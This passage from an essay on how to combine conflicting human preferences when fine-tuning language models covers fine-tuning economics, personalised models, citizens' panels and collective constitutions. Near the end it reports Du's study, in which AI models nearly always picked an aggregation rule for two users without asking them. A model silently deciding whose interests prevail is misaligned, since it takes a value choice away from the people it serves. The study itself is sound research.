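Adapters also let many customers share a processor. The server multiplies everyone's inputs by the shared matrix $M$ in one batch, then adds each customer's small correction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from a single processor, although moving them in and out of memory can still slow it down. Adapters reduce training compute by a smaller factor, since every step still passes through the full base model.

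The data may cost more than the computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that customers usually pay a fine-tuning fee based on the amount of training data and an inference fee based on later use. The customer also has to prepare the data. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, a team of lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions.

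Cheaper computing does not help every customer either. In the model that Qian and colleagues analyse, two competing firms buy fine-tuning from one provider. When computing costs fall, the provider's profit rises, but the firms' profits can fall. This might concern rival law firms, but not departments of one company.

### A shrinking market

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access that day. On 2 July, organisations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost access. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027.

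OpenAI will keep running tuned models until it retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a department that tuned GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity would have little more than a week to use the result, unless it could arrange dedicated capacity. The cost of a separate model therefore recurs, and a customer should compare it with the loss from compromise over the life of the base model. The preference data can still be used after that model is retired, though comparisons of an old model's answers are a less reliable guide for tuning a new one.

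OpenAI told developers by email that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). One participant in a thread on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power instead, but offered no evidence.

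When Sawers wrote in May, Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Anyone can also tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and keep the result for as long as they like. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize also described a divided market, in which a few specialised companies train models more than ever while everybody else works on prompts, tools and tests. These fine-tuning services all tune a model for one customer at a time, and a shared model with truthful payments is still only a proposal.

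### Prompts instead of training

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the cheapest alternative to training a separate model. If D2 simply prefers shorter answers, the provider can ask for them in D2's prompts, and the same model will then give $Y$ to D2 and $X$ to the others. This raises total utility to 76 with no extra training. The departments then need to compromise only on differences that instructions can't produce.

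Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, work out when training is worth the trouble. They compare fine-tuning on a set of examples with placing the same examples in the prompt. In their simplified model, a task has $d$ dimensions, and the base model's original training missed $m$ of them. With a large number $N$ of examples, the errors are roughly

$$\text{prompting: } \frac{2v(d-m)}{N} + m\tau, \qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \frac{2vd}{N},$$

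where $v$ is the variance of the noise in the examples and $\tau$ measures how much tasks vary in each missed dimension. Examples in a prompt help the model to use what it already knows, so the error $m\tau$ remains however many there are. Fine-tuning can learn the missed dimensions, at the price of an extra error of $2v/N$ in each. That is worthwhile once $N$ exceeds $2v/\tau$. With fewer or noisier examples, prompting can be the better choice.

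They tested this on artificial regression problems, using a version of GPT-2 with only 22 million parameters. The error from prompting levelled off as predicted. Fine-tuning did better than prompting with 500 examples and worse with very few. This setup is very different from a modern assistant, but the distinction seems useful. Current models can already write briefly, formally or in bullet points, so a prompt can meet many of the style preferences in this example. A hospital's unwritten conventions for discharge letters are more likely to need training.

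The choice also depends on how busy the service is. In the same model, each user pays for computing and waits for it, and the wait grows with everyone's total use. Fine-tuning needs more computing per example, so users switch to prompting when the service becomes crowded, even if fine-tuning would give better answers. A group that trains its own model therefore slows the service for the rest, and the rule for dividing groups into clusters does not account for this delay.

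Zhang and colleagues prove that offering fine-tuning as well as prompting never lowers a platform's maximum profit, if fine-tuning uses enough extra computing. At any price, the additional option can only increase the computing the platform sells. Among 21 major AI companies, the number offering both rose from two in 2021 to fifteen in 2025. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning goes against that trend. The theorem assumes a single platform and no fixed cost of maintaining a fine-tuning service, and either assumption could explain why it does not describe OpenAI's decision.

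### Menus and the price of a separate model

The cost $c$ to a group is the provider's price, which may be well above what the model costs to produce. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) studies a monopolist that sells input, output and fine-tuning tokens. More tokens of any kind improve the buyer's results, with diminishing returns.

They first ask who should fine-tune if tokens are available at cost. In one version of their model, a buyer has $s$ tasks, each worth $w$, and their condition for fine-tuning can be rearranged as

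$$s\,w^{1/(1-e)} > K\,c_z,$$

where $c_z$ is the cost of a fine-tuning token, $e$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly results respond to input and output tokens, and $K$ collects the other constants. Twice as many tasks justify fine-tuning at twice the cost. Value counts for more. If $e = 0.6$, tasks worth twice as much justify it at 5.7 times the cost, because the buyer also spends more tokens on each task and fine-tuning makes all of them more productive.

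A monopolist cannot see how much each buyer values the service, so it offers a menu and lets buyers choose. It makes the cheaper options worse so that high-value buyers won't choose them. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under further assumptions about how they vary with the number of tasks, the most profitable menu offers nothing to buyers below 0.5 and gives a buyer at 0.75 the service that would be efficient for a buyer at 0.5. Some groups will then share a model or go without, even though a separate model would be worth more to them than it costs to make.

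Such a menu can take the form of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee and its own prices per token. In the 2026 revision, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, buyers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at cost. Bergemann and colleagues find similar contracts in the price lists of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. They also analyse competition from open-source models, which limits what a leading provider can charge. This kind of menu charges buyers according to what they will pay for capacity, whereas the bills in the previous section charge a group for the loss its influence causes the others. That charge makes no sense once each group has its own model.

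### The case for personal models

The argument for giving D2 its own model could also justify separate models for smaller groups or individual users. Gârbacea argues that current practice trains models for an average user who may not exist. The problem grows when users differ in several ways. Suppose users split 60–40 on each of three independent matters, such as length, formality and technical depth, and the model follows the majority every time. Only 22 per cent of users then get what they prefer on all three. With ten such matters, the figure falls to 0.6 per cent.

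Gârbacea argues that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. Many people seem content with the models they have, but she replies that they have never tried a personalised one, and that average satisfaction hides the people whom the majority outvotes. The example partly supports her claim, because when D2 gets its own model, D1 and D3 keep their favourite style and D1's bill drops to zero. But the claim does not account for the costs that D2 no longer helps to pay or the computing that D2's model takes from others.

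Personal models would also remove the incentive to lie. A group that alone determines its model's behaviour gains nothing by misreporting what it wants.

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes existing systems that record a user's preferences as text in the prompt, as a vector, in trainable parameters such as an adapter, or in a database that the model consults. Each entry in the vector ranges from −1 to 1 and represents the user's attitude to one quality, such as length or practicality. The entries serve as that user's weights in a linear reward.

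Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15 to 30 per cent better than others on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. This is good evidence that information about a person helps a model predict what that person would write or choose. The benchmark does not measure the models' cost or their effect on anyone else, so the result is weaker evidence of their value to a company.

### Several answers to choose from

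One model can also serve people with different tastes by giving each of them several answers. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that for any number $k$ there is a policy with the following guarantee. Draw $k$ answers from it independently, and compare them with a single answer from any rival model. The chance that a random user finds at least one of the $k$ as good as the rival's is at least

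$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

That is 67 per cent for two answers and 90 per cent for nine. No method can promise more for every population.

The proof uses a contest between $k+1$ players, in which each supplies one answer and a random user picks a favourite. Such a contest always has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy and nobody can do better by switching. By symmetry, each player then wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. A rival model is equivalent to a player who switches, so it also beats the other $k$ answers at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. With $k=1$, this is Nash learning.

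Drawing more answers from a model trained by Nash learning may help very little. For the three departments, the model always gives $X$, and the 45 users in D2 would prefer one $Y$ to any number of copies of $X$. It is therefore guaranteed to match or beat any single style for only 55 per cent of users, however many answers are drawn. With two draws, a policy that splits evenly between $X$ and $Y$ does so for at least 85 per cent.

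A system that deliberately showed one answer in each of those two styles would give all users their favourite. The average utility would be 0.76, the same as with two separate models, compared with 0.625 for always giving $X$. This is worthwhile only if having to read a second answer reduces users' utility by less than 0.135 per request on average. The extra reading may be trivial for a two-line reply, but few people will read nine drafts of a report.

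Cai and Zheng acknowledge this problem. They suggest that an automatic selector could choose for the user, but it would make mistakes and need the same personal data as a personalised model. Their guarantee is also weaker for users who stop reading early. A policy designed for nine answers guarantees only 20 per cent to somebody who reads two. They have not yet tested the method on a language model.

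### The case for one model

A shared model can learn from everybody's data. The squared error of a fitted reward is of order $d/n$, for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. With 15 features and 20 comparisons from each person, that comes to 0.75 for one user of D3 and 0.05 when the data from all 15 users in the department are pooled. A personal reward model is therefore more accurate only for users whose tastes differ considerably from their department's. New users have supplied no comparisons. Gârbacea points to methods that need only a few examples per person, but those methods generally start from what the model has learned from other users.

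A person's preferences also change with the situation. Guan and colleagues note that someone may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and a sympathetic one in a casual chat, but that most personalised systems assume preferences stay the same. A model tuned to a user's past choices could fit them worse than a general model when the situation changes.

Personalisation may also reinforce people's existing views. A language model that learns someone's politics can summarise and interpret what they read, whereas a search engine can only select it. Gârbacea considers this a serious danger. She adds that a model which satisfies current preferences too well may leave people with little reason to reconsider them, and that a provider with a detailed profile could exploit a user's weaknesses. The profile is also sensitive because preferences about style can reveal a person's health or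 politics.

However, a shared model can also narrow opinion. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She proposes that personalised systems satisfy preferences while maintaining a minimum diversity of viewpoints, but gives no evidence of how well this would work.

Some answers affect people who never use the model. A sales team might be happiest with a model that exaggerates, and its customers would bear the cost. If everybody's model behaves differently, auditors and regulators also have far more behaviour to check, and users can no longer rely on others having received the same information. Gârbacea accepts these objections and limits personalisation accordingly:

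| What the model adapts | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly affects the user | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Personalise freely |
| Could reinforce harm | Value-laden topics, vulnerable users | Personalise with safeguards and user control |
| Affects other people or the facts | Accuracy, safety, harm to third parties | Same for everyone |

The three departments disagree about matters in the first row, where separate prompts or adapters seem clearly better than a forced compromise. The other two rows cover many of the most disputed matters. People disagree about whether a topic is value-laden or a reply is harmful, but a limit that applies to every model has to come from a single decision. Gârbacea would leave that decision to open deliberation that people can contest, so even a fully personalised system needs some way of combining conflicting views.

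## Who is counted and who picks the rule

Every method for combining conflicting views starts from a list of people. In the three-department example, the list was the company's 100 users, but a developer could have chosen a different one. If the developer hired equal numbers of annotators from each department and their choices were noiseless, $X$ would have a Borda score of 0.67 and $Y$ 0.50, so pooled training would favour $X$ instead of $Y$. The list could also include people who never use the model. If the departments send the model's answers to outside readers who get a utility of 1 from $Z$ and nothing from the other styles, adding 17 of these readers to the list is enough to give $Z$ the highest total utility.

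### Choosing the electorate

By default, the preferences that count are the annotators'. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour costs less in those countries. Paying customers' preferences also count if the provider sells influence, as in the payment scheme described earlier. Counting all users seems fairer, but a model also affects people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor consults one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting everyone affected, including the general public, but excludes the company that builds the system because it already has control. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals might need somebody to represent them.

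Nobody can poll everyone affected, so a smaller group has to stand in for them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods that select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives. They also describe a statistical correction. The developer trains a model $\psi$ to predict how a person with characteristics $f$ would rate answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then draws characteristics $f_1, \dots, f_N$ that match the affected population and combines the predicted ratings:

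$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\,\dots,\,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big),$$

where $W$ is the chosen welfare function. The annotators then supply evidence about how different people judge answers, but their numbers no longer determine how much each kind of person counts. This works only if the recorded characteristics predict preferences, and Halpern and colleagues argue that demographic ones do so poorly.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much it matters whose ratings are counted. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers on a sliding scale. They then simulated panels that each chose their favourite model for everybody in a representative sample of Americans. Small panels were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Panels of 100 men served the population worse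 than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people served the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but served non-white people worse.

No panel could have picked one model that most people liked best. People rated even the most popular model highest only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

### How far people disagree

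Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave similar scores. Participants disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, with ratings averaging 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

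The models' rankings also differed by region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since the order of the top ten models also varied considerably across random samples of 100 people.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences differed widely within countries but little between them. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The other three represented the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position.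 Most requests concerned one of two dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

Results looked similar across the five countries, but people within each country varied widely on both dimensions. Giving each country its own model would therefore have left most of this disagreement unresolved. The researchers suspect the countries looked similar because the requests were everyday rather than political.

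They also had 21 language models answer the same requests. The English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, and matched only 41 per cent of people's scores. This probably overstates the mismatch, because the scores leave out every case where someone chose the Llama default. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Leaving out those cases also reduces a typical American's record to about three choices on each dimension, so chance must account for some of the variation between people.

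The models' uniformity affects training because annotators can choose only among the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers to a request independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained a survival-oriented one. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60 and 53 per cent.

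Zhang and colleagues then tuned two Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers and judging the results. When the candidate answers were sampled in the ordinary way, the tuned models expressed the intended value better than the original about half the time, no better than chance. When the candidates were deliberately varied, they did so 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Consulting a representative group of people therefore helps little if the answers they would prefer are not among the candidates. The researchers used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, the dataset behind the tests of welfare floors described earlier.

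### Single answers or general principles

A developer can instead ask people how the model should behave in general. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training could not meet.

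Software then sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus",

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

which multiplies the shares of each group that agreed. Like the product rule for welfare, this penalises anything that one group rejects, but here a small group counts as much as a large one. A statement needed a score of about 0.723, or roughly 85 per cent support in both groups. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and reworded the statements as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

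They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were slightly less similar than the other model's to those of Americans, whatever their politics, apparently because it declined more often to give an opinion.

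The votes showed much less conflict than the surveys of single answers. For the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points. But people can easily endorse both helpfulness and caution until a request brings them into conflict, and the constitution had no rule for which principle should then prevail. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles. Kirk and colleagues found that the qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

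*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than thousands of choices by crowdworkers. It also points out that collecting principles this way is still a kind of majority rule.

### What to keep off the ballot

When annotators disagree about facts, it is reasonable to assume, as pooled training does, that they are noisy observers of a common truth. If 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Conitzer and colleagues list this kind of accuracy among the benefits of consulting many people. However, if a false answer is so convincing that each annotator is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. A developer should then rely on evidence or give experts more weight, even though this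 breaks the usual democratic rule that every vote counts equally.

A factual question can also have more than one good answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Picking a single winning answer would discard one date, although a reply could explain both.

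In one study, 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, and three of them rated three answers to each prompt. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and independent random judgements at that rate would produce at least two such answers for about 80 per cent of prompts. The 79 per cent figure is therefore evidence that people often accept several answers, but not that the answers reflect different cultural viewpoints.

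Safety limits often protect people outside the conversation, so users' preferences alone cannot settle them. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is still a value judgement. Bachmann and colleagues propose that everyone affected help choose the tests a system must pass before release. The pass mark would be the median of the thresholds people propose, because exaggerated proposals have little effect on a median. Kirk and colleagues raise the related problem of preferences that work against the person who holds them, such as wanting a humanlike assistant despite evidence of harm.

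Rights restrict voting in another way. Mishra applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which says that no rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also let at least two people decide their own private matters. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man have views on who should read a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, nobody reading it beats the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so every option loses to another.

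Mishra concludes that a democratically trained model cannot respect everyone's private preferences, and recommends separate models for narrower groups. The paper's example, about three descriptions of a political party, does not produce the conflict, because one description violates neither person's rights and goes against no unanimous preference. Sen's theorem is sound, but the conflict in his example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. A provider can avoid this conflict by letting each user control private settings, such as whether the assistant swears, and ignoring other users' preferences about those settings. Sen's result is therefore a reason to exclude private matters from a collective vote, but not shared ones.

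### Who may choose the rule

Mishra also argues from Arrow's theorem that no single voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms. The usual answer, which Conitzer and colleagues also give, is to drop the independence of irrelevant alternatives condition, which leaves many imperfect rules that treat all voters equally. *Mission Impossible* argues more broadly that no single policy can satisfy groups with conflicting moral judgements about the same case. That is true, but a collective decision can be fair without satisfying everyone.

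These replies don't undermine Mishra's practical advice that each developer should publish its voting rule with the model's other documentation. Two developers could train on identical judgements and produce different models because they combined the judgements differently.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule deliberately, using results from social choice theory about each option. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to prevent mistakes such as giving near-duplicate answers extra influence. In one version of their proposal, several people rank the answers to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model. Anyone could then inspect the rule and test the effect of replacing it.

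Openness does not settle who has the authority to choose the rule. Suppose the three departments vote on whether to maximise the sum, the product or the minimum of their utilities, and can foresee the resulting policies. D1 and D3 do best under the sum, so it wins by 55 votes to 45, and D2 gets its least favourite style every time. When people know what each rule will give them, a vote on the rule is just a vote on the outcome. Choosing the rule before anyone has seen the preference data would make it harder to vote out of self-interest, although a large department might still guess that it would do well under a majority rule.

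Bachmann and colleagues want questions about how much weight each group gets to go to a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. They also argue that fine-tuning is too late a stage at which to begin. Their proposal identifies collective decisions throughout development:

- whether to build the system at all
- which data to collect and how to label them
- which design and training objectives to use
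- how to fine-tune the model and whether to release it
- which sources and principles guide it once it is running

For each stage, they look for a matching problem in social choice theory. For example, selecting a few tests from a long list resembles electing a committee. They also treat the finished system as a voting rule that takes a request and everyone's stated preferences, then returns an answer. An auditor could then count how often taking part leaves a person worse off, or how often the system gives one answer when everyone prefers another that was available. Equal treatment is not a sufficient test, because a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally.

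Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework for analysis. They do not design particular institutions, test any with real participants, or explain why a company would give up control.

### When the model picks the rule

A deployed model may also have to combine preferences itself, for example when two people ask it where they should eat. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, examined what three models do in that position: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each task gave two people's ratings of five options. In one case the ratings were:

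| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but leaves the first person with 1. Option D totals only 8 but gives both people 4, so it wins under maximin.

Du used 1,000 sets of random ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. The two rules picked different options in 600 of each. Du gave each model every set under three conditions, in which the user said nothing about how to combine the ratings, kept that decision for themselves, or delegated it to the model.

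When the user didn't say how to weigh the two people's interests, the models nearly always recommended an option without asking. The table covers the cases in which the rules disagreed. Its last four columns show how often a recommendation matched the option with the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations matched maximin.

| Model | Recommended without being told who decides | Random ratings, user silent | Film ratings, user silent | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, delegated |
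|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic does not explain the differences. But the models had no fixed rule of their own. Repeating an identical prompt changed the outcome in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 20 per cent for Claude and 10 per cent for Qwen. When two people let a model settle their disagreement, the rule therefore depends partly on chance and partly on which company's model they use.

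A simple instruction reserving the decision for the user largely solved this. With it, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 conflicting cases, and almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the user to choose. They usually still gave a direct recommendation when both people had the same favourite, although Qwen did so only 83 per cent of the time. Du's tasks involved two people, explicit scores and a single exchange, so the models might be less likely to detect the choice of rule in an ordinary conversation.

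### Are preferences the right thing to count?

All these proposals combine what people prefer or approve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences are the wrong target. People construct them from reasons and values, and a preference alone does not show whether the reason behind it is good. For example, a reward model records the same vote from an annotator who prefers a refusal because the advice would be dangerous and one who prefers it because the topic is embarrassing.

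The objection is strongest when it concerns the data. An annotator who compares two answers is often judging which one better meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that such comparisons are judgements against context-specific criteria, not the true preferences of the end users. Adding them up as utilities therefore does not measure anyone's welfare. A better voting rule cannot fix this, because the Borda count, the maximal lottery and maximin would all start from the same misinterpreted data. The mistake may be widespread, since *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

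Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate them. Those standards would give a developer grounds to reject a cruel or uninformed preference, no matter how many people shared it.

One reply is that preferences are good enough for much of what fine-tuning governs. If D2's users want short answers, a good assistant gives them short answers, and no deeper standard is needed to explain why. Where standards do matter, people disagree about them too, and combining their judgements leads to its own paradoxes. Suppose a model should refuse a request only if the information is dangerous and the user is likely to misuse it.

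| Reviewer | Dangerous? | Likely misuse? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a refusal and a majority still votes against refusing. The developer again has to choose a rule, this time whether to count votes on the reasons or on the conclusion. Negotiation might produce agreement, but if it fails, a default decision applies, and reviewers who prefer that default have less reason to compromise.

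The critique does give developers a reason to collect more than annotators' choices. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44 per cent of their comparisons in their own words. Such explanations could help a developer distinguish someone who dislikes long answers from someone who thinks an answer is unsafe, and handle the two objections differently.
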